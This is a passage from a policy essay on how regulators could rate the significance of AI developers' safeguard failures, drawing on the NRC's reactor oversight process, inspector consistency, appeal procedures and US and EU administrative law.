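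Cautious ratings also give developers a reason to produce evidence. If uncertainty lowered the significance ratings of a developer's findings, the developer would do better not to test its safeguards. Giving untested log review no credit, as the chemical industry's rules would, removes the incentive to avoid testing.

Developers can't supply all the missing evidence, however. No company knows how many people are trying to build a biological weapon, so assuming a pessimistic number of attempts would penalize every developer equally without teaching them anything. It seems fairer to be cautious about facts the developer could have measured and to use a best estimate for the rest. This would depart from the NRC's preference for realism, but AI inspectors have no equivalent of the NRC's own models for checking owners' claims.

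Using the mean already provides some of this incentive. If better tests narrowed the distribution so that the 95th percentile was three times the median instead of ten, the mean would fall from 2.6×10⁻⁴ to 1.2×10⁻⁴ with the median unchanged. If the 95th percentile were 100 times the median, the mean would be 5×10⁻³.

### The case against caution

If every rating is cautious, most findings may be red. At the top of the experts' range, the missing filter adds 2.7×10⁻⁵ to the risk each day, so any outage longer than four days would be red. A year-long outage would get the same rating as a five-day one, although it added 73 times as much risk. Inspectors with time for only a few thorough investigations could not use the ratings to choose among dozens of red findings.

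Raising the thresholds can correct for cautious estimates only if every estimate is too high by about the same factor. If all of them were ten times too high, thresholds ten times higher would restore the original ratings. But cautious estimates usually aren't that uniform, because the less anyone knows about a safeguard, the more pessimistic its bounding estimate will be. Two findings with the same best estimate could get different colors because one concerned a well-studied filter and the other a new one. Drouin and colleagues similarly argue that conservative analysis of reactors exaggerates some contributors to risk and can hide the ones that matter most.

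Caution also accumulates when analysts apply it at every step. Suppose the number of attempts and the miss rates of the three remaining layers each have a 95th percentile three times their median. An analyst who uses all four high values gets 8×10⁻³, which is 3⁴, or 81, times the result from the medians. If the four uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the true 95th percentile of the result is only nine times the median, or 8.9×10⁻⁴. The analyst intended a 5% chance that the figure is too low, but the actual chance is about one in 2,000.

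The remedy is to keep every input realistic, combine the distributions, and choose a percentile of the final result. This takes more work than multiplying four pessimistic numbers, and it depends on the experts' distributions being roughly right. A quick bounding estimate is still useful for dismissing a finding.

### Practical rules

An inspector does not have to choose one degree of caution for every purpose. Four rules would each handle the uncertainty differently.

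| Rule | What the inspector might publish about the filter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a range | White to red | Does not determine a response |
| Attach a confidence grade | Red, low confidence | The developer may argue that the rating should not count |
| Start with a cautious rating and a deadline | Provisionally red, final rating to follow | The public may treat it as final |
| Separate urgent action from the record | Close the route now and rate the finding later | Needs two estimates and two explanations |

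A range is the most honest option, but a rule that triggers a special inspection after a set number of red findings can't be applied to a finding rated "white to red", so the inspector would still have to name one color and publish the range beside it.

A confidence grade is easier to read, if it is defined. It could be high if the middle 90% of the distribution fits within one color, medium if it covers two, and low if it covers more. For the missing filter, that range runs from 9.9×10⁻⁶ to 9.9×10⁻⁴, from the top of white well into red, so the grade is low. A low grade should not automatically reduce the response, because developers would then again benefit from having poor evidence. The grade could instead determine whether the follow-up starts with testing the safeguard or correcting the cause.

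A cautious first rating puts pressure on the developer to reply, but the process also needs a rule for when it doesn't. Under the NRC's current rules, if an operator cannot supply enough information about a "greater than green" finding in a reasonable time, the review panel makes its final decision on the best available information, which the agency defines as information that is accessible, applicable and ready to use at the time. A stricter rule would let the cautious rating stand. For AI, the stricter rule seems right if the developer should have recorded the missing information, such as logs from the affected route, but wrong if the information is something nobody has. Under either rule, the process should be much faster than at Nine Mile Point, where the final rating came almost eight months after the event.

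The most useful rule is probably to separate decisions about urgent action from the recorded significance rating. The NRC already does this to some extent. After a serious event, its staff quickly evaluate the risk to decide how to respond, but they don't treat the result as the significance of any finding. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require upper-bound estimates, while a rough or even low estimate may be enough for setting priorities.

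When an inspector discovers that the filter is off, they should use the worst credible figure to decide what to do that day. The developer's customers will lose some business if the route closes for a few days, but the developer can reopen it as soon as the filter works. For the permanent record, the inspector should use the mean, because people will compare the finding with others and count it towards the developer's overall performance. For the distribution above, the recorded rating would be red, with low confidence. If later tests showed that the three remaining layers were as good as the developer claimed, the inspector could lower the rating to yellow, but the decision to close the route would still have been correct.

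## Getting the same rating from different inspectors

Two inspectors may rate the same failing differently even when their agency has settled how cautious its ratings should be. The NRC designed its color ratings to prevent this, but for years its regional offices reported minor problems at very different rates. AI oversight bodies could easily have the same problem, and would take longer to notice it because they would have far fewer findings.

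### The 2013 study of regional differences

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared the results of the NRC's four regional offices and found the largest differences in "nonescalated" findings. These consist of green findings and the least severe violations under traditional enforcement. They made up 98% of all violations, according to CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) reproduced GAO's regional figures for 2000 to 2012 in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2014* (2015).

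| Region | Reactors | Nonescalated findings | Per reactor | Per 1,000 inspection hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 | 3.5 |
| Northeast | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 | 4.5 |
| Midwest | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 | 6.2 |
| West | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 | 8.1 |

The West reported 2.7 times as many findings per reactor as the Southeast. Inspection time explains little of this, since the West still reported 2.3 times as many per hour of inspection. The number of serious findings varied less between regions, which the NRC attributed to the closer review such findings get. But there were only about 220 serious findings in 13 years, so a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

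NRC staff suggested that reactor age and inspection hours might explain the gap, but GAO said the data supported neither explanation. The staff also suggested that many southeastern plants shared an owner and that a large company can put more resources into maintenance, which GAO thought might be right. GAO also thought that western inspectors might enforce the rules more aggressively, and that regions might interpret the guidance differently because minor findings get little review.

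Some of the variation between plants was probably real. Kewaunee and Perry were among the five sites with the most minor violations per reactor, and also among the five with the most serious ones.

In its formal response, the NRC (2013) agreed that the numbers differed and promised to investigate, but maintained that its process was reliable. It then gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same set of low-significance cases to assess. According to UCS, the Northeast and Southeast rated them less severely than the Midwest and West did, the same pattern as in GAO's figures. This is the best evidence that inspectors' judgment accounted for part of the gap, because every office assessed the same cases. UCS adds that a finding rated green in one region might be white or yellow in another, but the exercise can't show that because it covered only very minor issues.

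The NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) reports that the follow-up study confirmed the regional differences. Staff concluded that some guidance needed clarifying and that training might differ between regions. They saw no connection between the differences and inspectors' experience. The agency's annual self-assessments had focused on significant issues, so the inconsistency lasted longer than it might otherwise have.

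### Finding, recording and rating

An office can report more findings because its inspectors notice more problems, because they write up more of what they notice, or because they rate the same problems more severely. GAO's figures cannot separate these causes.

Suppose two regions each have 100 problems. Inspectors in one region notice 50 and call 40 of them more than minor, while inspectors in the other notice 80 and also call 40 of them more than minor. Both regions report 40 findings, so comparing their totals would make the inspectors look consistent. The NRC generally does not document minor issues, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021), so it could not easily detect the difference from its records.

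The regions also counted violations and inspection hours differently. UCS reports that one region would record a violation with eight examples as one violation, while another would record eight. Some regions counted only the time spent examining equipment as inspection hours, while others included preparation and report writing. An AI oversight body would need counting rules before its first inspection. For example, if one faulty update turns off a filter on three access routes, inspectors have to know whether to record one finding or three.

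One partial check is to compare the problems inspectors find with those that become evident without an inspection, for instance when a pump fails. The number of these self-revealed problems depends less on how strict inspectors are. The NRC reported in 2026 that self-revealed green findings had fallen by 25% to 50% over about 20 years. Inspector-identified findings fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again. The pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020, but the agency attributes part of the earlier fall to changes in how staff interpreted "more than minor".

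Errors in the records can also look like disagreement between inspectors. The inspector general's auditors concluded that NRC staff followed the guidance when screening issues. But of 142 traditional-enforcement violations the auditors checked, staff had entered 50 incorrectly in the agency's database, and five of those had the wrong significance determination.

### Did the regions converge?

The NRC trained its inspectors in 2015 on how to apply the threshold for green findings, and it says the regions then became more consistent. UCS's *The Terrible Thirteen* found that the West still had more than twice as many green findings per plant as the Southeast in 2022–2024, so the gap may have narrowed but it remained large.

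The NRC admits that it gave the training only once and that the effect fades as inspectors leave. In 2023, 15 of the 26 resident inspector positions in the western region gained or lost an inspector, according to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*.

These differences have had limited consequences so far because green findings do not move a plant to a higher level of oversight, however many it has. Grand Gulf in Mississippi received 27 in 2024 and stayed in the top performance category, alongside a plant with two. UCS wants the NRC to consider the total number of green findings. That might reveal badly run plants earlier, but it would also make a plant's treatment depend more on which regional office inspects it.

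### The 2026 change to "more than minor"

Until May 2026, inspectors decided whether a deficiency was more than minor before they entered the significance determination process. The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* identifies several phrases in the old screening questions that the agency had never defined. One question was whether an issue could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". Even inspectors with similar training could answer differently. The agency's published examples of minor issues also relied on vague ideas, such as reasonable doubt about whether equipment would work.

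The NRC has now moved the test into the significance process, where inspectors answer questions specific to each kind of failing. The new test requires some "actual impact", and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives examples of its criteria. If a safety system could still do its job without repairs, temporary measures or a new analysis, the deficiency is minor. If it needed any of these, the finding is green. A finding is also green if equipment designed for floods, earthquakes or severe weather was degraded for between 24 hours and 14 days. Two inspectors can check the hours against the same records, but they can't check a "potential" for something worse that way.

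Staff who disagree with a screening result can still propose a different one. Under the NRC's 2026 procedure, an Inspection Finding Review Board must first meet to agree on the approach, and the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight at headquarters must then approve it. This should help consistency, because one office sees every region's proposed departures.

Inspectors still use some judgment. If headquarters agrees, they can record a problem that falls short of the new test if it is new, keeps recurring or involves a "substantial" loss of margin. The agency also warns that giving inspectors new freedom to choose what to examine could lead to differences between regions.

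The revision also raised the threshold for a finding. If regional totals converge before the planned review in 2028, clearer questions may have helped, or inspectors may be recording fewer of the cases they used to disagree about. The NRC could find out which by giving all its regions another common set of cases.

The agency's staff recognized that a higher threshold could also hide repeated failures that operators fix quickly without addressing the cause. They added a section to inspection reports that lists noteworthy problems below the threshold, so that later inspectors can follow them up. An AI inspector should keep a similar list, since several brief filter outages may point to a bad update process even if each is minor.

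### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of findings that two inspectors rate the same, but it is misleading when most findings are green. Suppose two inspectors independently rate the same 100 findings, with these results:

| | Second inspector: green | Second inspector: above green |
|---|---|---|
| First inspector: green | 84 | 6 |
| First inspector: above green | 6 | 4 |

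They agree on 88 findings, which sounds good. But each calls 90 findings green, so if they assigned their ratings at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows that when one inspector rates a finding above green, the other agrees only four times in ten.

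Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If each inspector had called 50 findings green and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. An agency should therefore publish the full table along with kappa. When the ratings use all four colors, the agency can use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between green and red as worse than one between green and white.

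Computer security specialists do a similar task with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which uses a formula and a set of fixed questions to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control of a program without a password scores 9.8, or "critical". If the rater decides that the victim must first click a link, the score falls to 8.8, or "high".

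Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some CVSS questions inconsistently even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% rated the severity of flaws from the first survey differently than they had before. A formula guarantees the same score only when people give the same answers.

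### What AI oversight bodies could do

An AI oversight body could start with worked reference cases, each with the evidence, the correct rating and the reasons for it. One case might be the 40-day filter outage. Others could each change one fact, so that the outage lasts four days, the filter misses half of all attempts, or nobody has tested log review. Raters would then learn which facts should change the rating.

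There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a real case would not hide its identity. Raters might also remember the original decision. Invented cases avoid both problems, though they are usually tidier than real evidence. The NRC tells its staff to test a new method before adopting it, preferably on real examples, and to involve the regional offices. AI oversight bodies could do the same with a mixture of real and invented cases.

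Blind double rating would show whether the training worked. Two raters receive the same file and record their ratings and reasons before they discuss it. The NRC's regions produced about 830 nonescalated findings a year in GAO's study, so double-rating a tenth of them would have given 83 comparisons a year. An AI body with 12 findings a year would need more than eight years to reach 100 comparisons, even if it double-rated every finding. Even 100 comparisons would give only an imprecise estimate of agreement. In the example above, a rough 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0 to 0.7.

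Invented cases can supply the missing numbers. If six raters each assess the same 50 cases, the organizer can compare 15 pairs of raters. About half the cases should be serious or close to a boundary, because a set of mostly obvious green findings would reveal little about whether raters agree. The organizer should also repeat some old cases without warning to check whether any rater's standards have drifted.

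Comparing raters with a reference and correcting them is called calibration, and it has to continue as people leave and systems change. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supports structured refresher training for all the NRC's regional inspectors, which would address the weakness of the one-time course in 2015.

Shared files test only how people rate problems, not whether they find them. To test detection, a developer could plant ten known faults in a copy of its system and have two teams inspect it separately. If one team finds eight and the other finds four, training them to assign the same colors will not fix the difference in how many faults they find.

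Panels drawn from several offices could review findings near the boundary between two ratings and any proposed departure from the rules. For AI, the members might come from different evaluators and public bodies. Because the pool would be small, the same few people could end up on every panel. That would make the ratings consistent without showing that anyone else could reproduce them. Members should therefore rate each case privately before the panel discusses it, as in expert elicitation.

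Having inspectors visit other sites would also help. The NRC expects resident inspectors to spend at least a week a year at another plant, and in 2023 only two of 116 positions missed this target. An AI inspector who has worked with only one developer may come to see its habits as normal. Visits to other developers would correct this but would require strict rules to protect trade secrets.

Published reasons let outsiders check whether similar cases get similar ratings. A form like the one for Appendix M's attributes would show whether two raters disagreed about the facts or about how much the facts mattered. The NRC found written criteria useful when rating unsecured security documents. Its earlier method relied on qualitative factors and managers' discretion. The NRC said this method did not give consistent or repeatable results, so it switched to a decision tree.

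When there are few findings, inspectors will rely heavily on each published AI decision as a precedent. If an early rating is wrong, later inspectors may copy it to stay consistent. The oversight body should therefore review its reference cases regularly and, when it changes one, say which past ratings would also change.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong rating

High agreement does not show that ratings are correct. If every inspector accepts a developer's untested claim about log review, and log review stops nobody, they will all underestimate the risk from the missing filter by the same factor of ten. Calibration could make this worse by teaching new inspectors to accept the same claim.

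GAO's figures also didn't show whether the West was too strict or the Southeast too lenient. Training every inspector to match the Southeast would have closed the gap even if the Southeast was missing real problems. An AI oversight body should therefore have someone test a sample of safeguards after inspectors rate them, and correct the reference cases when the results contradict what the raters assumed.

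## Disputing a rating, and when a rating is arbitrary

Inspectors may all agree on a rating that the inspected organization thinks is wrong. The NRC lets a reactor's operator reply before a color rating becomes final and gives it a narrow right of appeal afterwards. An AI developer could also argue that any rating made without a validated risk model is arbitrary. That depends on what "arbitrary" means, and courts have had to answer a similar question about other decisions made under scientific uncertainty.

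### The review panel and the preliminary color

Under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), four managers vote on any proposed rating above green. One comes from the office that did the inspection. The other three are responsible for the inspection program, the technical analysis and enforcement. Before they meet, a second risk analyst reviews any core damage calculation, checking whether other assumptions would have been equally valid and whether the result is consistent with similar past cases.

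The panel doesn't have to be unanimous, but all four members must generally accept the outcome. If they don't, each writes a one-page statement of their position and they meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still disagree, more senior managers take over.

The agency then sends the operator a letter with the preliminary color. The letter must explain the basis for the color well enough for the operator to see what further information might matter, but it leaves out the panel's worksheets.

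The operator has ten days to say how it will respond and 40 days to respond, either in writing or at a conference. At a conference, NRC staff explain their assumptions and the operator says which it disputes. Members of the public can watch, record the meeting and question staff afterwards, but they can't take part. Conferences on security findings are closed to the public.

If the NRC rejects the operator's arguments, its final letter must explain why. The agency's 255-day goal ends with this letter, so it doesn't include time for an appeal.

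### The appeal and its limits

Only the operator can appeal, and only if it replied to the preliminary rating. The NRC (2024) accepts three grounds for seeking a lower rating:

- staff departed from their own guidance or did not justify the rating
- staff ignored facts about the plant that the operator had already given them
- the operator has new information that it had told staff it was preparing

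An operator can't appeal the assumptions in a risk model if staff recorded why they rejected the operator's alternative. This excludes many of the most important disputes. If the NRC had rated the Nine Mile Point finding white and explained why it assumed a minimum probability for combined human errors, the operator probably could not have appealed that assumption.

The operator has 30 days to appeal. The regional administrator or office director responsible for the inspection then has 30 days to decide whether to hear the case, and headquarters must agree. If they accept it, a panel of at least two technical experts and an enforcement specialist reviews the rating, and the agency should announce the result within 45 days. Only one panel member has to be new to the case. The panel can recommend a better or worse color.

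If every step takes the full time allowed, the dispute ends 360 days after the NRC identified the problem. Meanwhile, the NRC counts the disputed color in the Action Matrix until it tells the operator in writing that the color has changed, so an operator can't put off extra inspections just by appealing. The NRC has a similar rule for reactors under construction.

### The stuck valve at Browns Ferry

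On 23 October 2010, a valve failed to open at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as operators prepared a reactor for refueling. The valve also belonged to an emergency cooling system, and the NRC concluded that part of that system had been inoperable since at least March 2009.

According to the Times Free Press, the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), argued at a conference in April 2011 that the valve had a manufacturing defect and would have opened a few moments later. The NRC disagreed and rated the finding red on 9 May. The Associated Press (2011) counted only five red findings since the rating system began.

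TVA appealed. It accepted that the valve's failure was serious but denied that its testing program was deficient. A spokesman told the Times Free Press that if TVA's program was deficient, so was every other program the NRC required. The NRC's regional administrator, Victor McCree, refused to hear the appeal because the agency had already considered TVA's points, but he ordered an independent review.

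In its *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), the NRC kept the finding red and ruled out any further appeal, but it set aside the question of what the testing code required, acknowledging that its own staff and industry experts disagreed. It instead described TVA's failing more broadly, as inadequate programs for ensuring that motor-driven valves would work. A test in October 2008 had produced evidence that the valve's disc had come off its stem, but TVA's procedure had no proper criteria for judging the test. TVA had also wrongly left the valve out of another testing program.

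This was the third description of the failing. The NRC had blamed poor design control and maintenance in its preliminary finding (NRC, 2011), then the testing program in its May rating. The color stayed the same because it was based on the effect of the broken valve, whichever failing had caused it. The 2008 test is strong evidence that TVA could have found the fault much earlier. But TVA had no formal way to contest the final description, and it told the Times Free Press that the extra oversight would cost millions of dollars. Giving TVA a short period to reply to the new reasons would have been fairer and would hardly have delayed the inspections.

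### How often appeals succeed

By one count, no appeal had changed a finding's color as of August 2019. Uhle (2019), in *Request for Changes to the Significance Determination Appeal Process*, wrote to the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The institute found records of 12 appeals since 1999 and the decisions in ten of them. Five of those ten were from before 2008, and the NRC heard and rejected them all. It narrowed the grounds for appeal in January 2008 and refused to hear the next five.

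Ten cases are too few to show that appeals are hopeless. Even if one appeal in four succeeded on average, ten in a row would fail about 6% of the time. Operators may also win their strongest cases at the earlier stage, as at Nine Mile Point. Still, nobody is known to have won an appeal, so the process does little to reassure operators that it can correct mistakes.

Uhle objected that appeals go to the official responsible for the original decision, and that the grounds exclude most substantive disagreements. The institute wanted operators to be able to appeal to the NRC's executive director, as they can when the agency orders changes to an existing plant. In 2021, the NRC gave operators the option of a public meeting after it accepts an appeal, but kept the three grounds. That procedure was still in force in July 2026, according to the NRC.

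### When someone thinks a rating is too low

If only the operator can object to a rating, the process will tend to correct ratings that are too high and miss those that are too low. Suppose 20 of 100 ratings are wrong, ten too high and ten too low. If operators' objections correct half of the ratings that are too high, five will remain too high and ten too low. The average rating will then be too lenient, even though every correction was justified.

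NRC employees can argue for stricter treatment of a finding by filing a formal dissent. One dissent concerned a white finding about a radioactive waste shipment from the Columbia plant in Washington State. The plant had looked for similar problems only in other waste shipments, and NRC inspectors accepted this. The review panel agreed with the dissenter that this search was too narrow, since the causes included inaccurate radiation surveys and poor procedures for cleaning up the fuel pool (NRC, *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report*, 2018). Another employee disputed the significance rating of a loss of cooling at Grand Gulf (Pedersen, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*).

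The NRC told Congress in *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025) that it had changed how it handles internal disagreements, so that the effort matches the safety significance of the issue. That makes sense for most disputes, but it would be circular if the agency used a disputed green rating to decide that an objection to the rating deserved little attention.

Members of the public can petition the NRC to take enforcement action, but such a petition is not an appeal of a finding's color rating. After the Browns Ferry finding, a petitioner asked the NRC to fine TVA and its chief executive and to suspend or revoke the plant's license. US courts have generally declined to review the NRC's refusals of such petitions because they leave most decisions not to enforce to the agency.

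For AI, members of the public are most at risk from an underrated finding. An oversight body could let anyone request a review if they have new evidence, such as a test showing that a supposedly working safeguard fails. It would have to publish its low ratings too, so that people know about the ratings they might want to challenge.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

A developer that calls a rating arbitrary could mean at least four different things.

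| What "arbitrary" could mean | Does the lack of a validated model make a rating arbitrary in this sense? |
|---|---|
| The rater gave no reasons | No |
| The rater treated like cases differently | No, but it makes this harder to avoid |
| The reasons have no connection to the evidence | Only if the rating claims more than the evidence supports |
| The rating could have been different | Yes, to some extent |

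A rater can give reasons for a rating without a model, and a model's output counts as a reason only if someone explains the assumptions behind it. In an earlier version of its appeal procedure, the NRC (2002) expected the explanation of a color rating to let a knowledgeable reader reconstruct the logic. An AI inspector could meet that standard by listing which layers of protection remained, how well each performed in tests, and how these facts led to the rating.

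Without a model, raters have more room to weigh the same facts differently, so it is harder to treat like cases alike. But a model does not guarantee consistency, as shown by the tenfold difference between the flood estimates for Callaway and Wolf Creek. Having two people rate the same finding without seeing each other's rating would show how often raters disagree.

The developer's argument is strongest on the evidence. Suppose an inspector says the 40-day filter outage added a risk of 9.9×10⁻⁵. If nobody has data on how many people attempt such misuse, the evidence doesn't support that figure, however carefully the inspector explains it. But the inspector could make a smaller claim, such as that the outage removed one of four layers and the other three each missed about a tenth of test requests. Tests can confirm or refute that without a model of the whole path to a catastrophe.

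Sometimes even the smaller claim does not rule out any rating. If the same evidence supports green and red equally well, choosing either is arbitrary, and the inspector should say the significance is undetermined. The inspector can still require the developer to fix the filter.

A rating made without a model could have been different, since a panel might have drawn the line between two ratings elsewhere or given a safeguard less credit. The same is true of the NRC's threshold of one in a million, which people also chose, and of a speed limit of 50, which could have been 45. Such a choice is unfair mainly if someone makes it after seeing whom it will affect. An oversight body can avoid this by fixing its thresholds and rules before it rates anyone.

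### What US courts require

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A decision is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A decision is also arbitrary if it is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could explain it.

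The government lost because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court accepted that agencies must often act under uncertainty, but said that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" does not justify a decision.

Earlier the same month, in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court upheld an NRC assumption that looked much weaker. In licensing reactors, the agency had assumed that radioactive waste would not escape after burial, although no permanent repository existed. The Court said that judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", but the NRC still had to explain itself. The agency had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and balanced it with a pessimistic assumption that all the gases in the waste would escape before the repository was sealed.

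A decision based on incomplete data is not necessarily arbitrary either. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld looser rules on media ownership despite sparse evidence about their effect on ownership by women and minorities. It noted that agencies often lack perfect data and that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require them to commission studies.

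A US agency could therefore probably defend a rating made without a validated model if it explained its reasoning, addressed the developer's main objections and admitted what it did not know. A developer would not win just by showing that another rating was also reasonable. The agency would have a harder time defending its ratings if it gave untested log review full credit for one developer and none for another without explaining why. The legal test covers the first three meanings of "arbitrary" fairly well.

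*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires courts to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. If a law let an agency act against "catastrophic risk", a court would decide whether a missing safeguard could count as one when no harm had occurred. *Loper Bright* left deference to agencies on facts and policy in place, and the Supreme Court relied on *Baltimore Gas* again in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Congress could reduce this uncertainty by expressly authorizing an agency to set significance ratings.

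### Whether a court would review a color at all

Courts normally review only final agency actions. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A color upheld on appeal seems to meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful. A red finding leads to more inspections and possibly large costs, yet in *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980) the Supreme Court held that the expense of responding to an agency's complaint did not make the complaint final.

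An operator would have a much better case against a fine or a shutdown order than against the rating alone, and could attack the reasoning behind the color as part of that case. A legislature that wants AI developers to be able to challenge ratings in court should therefore say so. Otherwise, linking a rating directly to a fine or a ban would make court review more likely, but would also give developers more reason to fight every rating.

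The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover private evaluators such as METR. If METR called a lapse serious, the developer could publish a rebuttal, but it could seek court review only of what a government agency did with METR's conclusion.

### The right to be heard in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual decision that would harm them, and it requires the institution to give reasons. The AI Act applies these principles to fines on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and give the developer a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

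In the EU, as in the United States, a rating that led only to more questions might not be open to challenge. EU courts generally review only acts with binding legal effects, not the preparatory steps that lead to them.

When a decision involves complex science, EU judges mostly look for manifest errors and check that the evidence is reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists could not say how likely the drug was to make infections in people harder to treat. The court said authorities could act before the risk was fully proved, but not on conjecture alone. An AI regulator would similarly need test results or other evidence that a safeguard had failed, even if it could not calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

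### Anthropic's withdrawn models and the leaked bill

The US government has already acted against AI models without anything like the NRC's process. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

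Nobody outside the government can judge whether a decision was arbitrary without seeing the reasons and the evidence, and that is a bigger problem here than the lack of a validated model. A court might not have helped Anthropic either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual arbitrary-and-capricious review. If Commerce relied on that law, Anthropic would mostly have had to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

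At the other extreme is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore have to persuade a judge before acting, whereas in an ordinary challenge the agency acts first and the developer has to show that the decision was unreasonable.

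Few findings about safeguards could meet that standard. In the filter example, the chance of a successful attempt during the outage was only about one in 10,000. The lapse could deserve a severe rating without making a catastrophe imminent. The lack of a validated model would also matter much more, because the government would have to prove how large and how close the danger was.

It seems better to require stronger proof for more disruptive actions. Limited evidence could be enough for an inspector to order a developer to close one access route for a few days, with a quick review afterwards. Withdrawing a whole model for months should require stronger evidence and an independent decision maker, but not proof that disaster is imminent.

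### Reasons that the public cannot read

Outside evaluators' reports may also leave out some of the reasons, since Anthropic can require narrow redactions and OpenAI can remove confidential information. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a full account of how to get past a biology filter would help attackers. The NRC handles the same problem with security findings by putting the details in a non-public attachment and telling the public only that the finding is greater than green.

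A redaction becomes a problem when it removes the fact that determined the rating. Whoever reviews a disputed rating should see the unredacted report. The public version should mark each redaction, and the evaluator should state whether the remaining text supports the rating. Otherwise, a developer could redact the evidence for a rating and then publicly call the rating baseless.

### When the dispute outlasts the model

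The NRC's 360 days would be too long for AI. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical for cyberattacks in seven months. A developer could withdraw a model before anyone decided whether a finding about its filter was serious, and then argue that the dispute no longer mattered.

A finding about one model would often still matter after that model is replaced, because the developer may use the same filter, update process or staff for the next one. The finding should therefore stay on the developer's record and identify both the model and the safeguard that failed.

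An AI oversight body could set deadlines in days for the developer's reply and in weeks for an appeal. Like the NRC, it could keep the rating in force during the dispute if its only effect was more inspection. If the rating kept a model off the market, the developer should get a much faster hearing, because winning an appeal would help little once the model was obsolete.

The developer should also have to keep a copy of the model, the safeguards and the relevant logs until the dispute ends, so that a reviewer can repeat the tests. If the developer deletes any of this material during the dispute, the reviewer should not give it the benefit of any doubt that the deleted material could have resolved.
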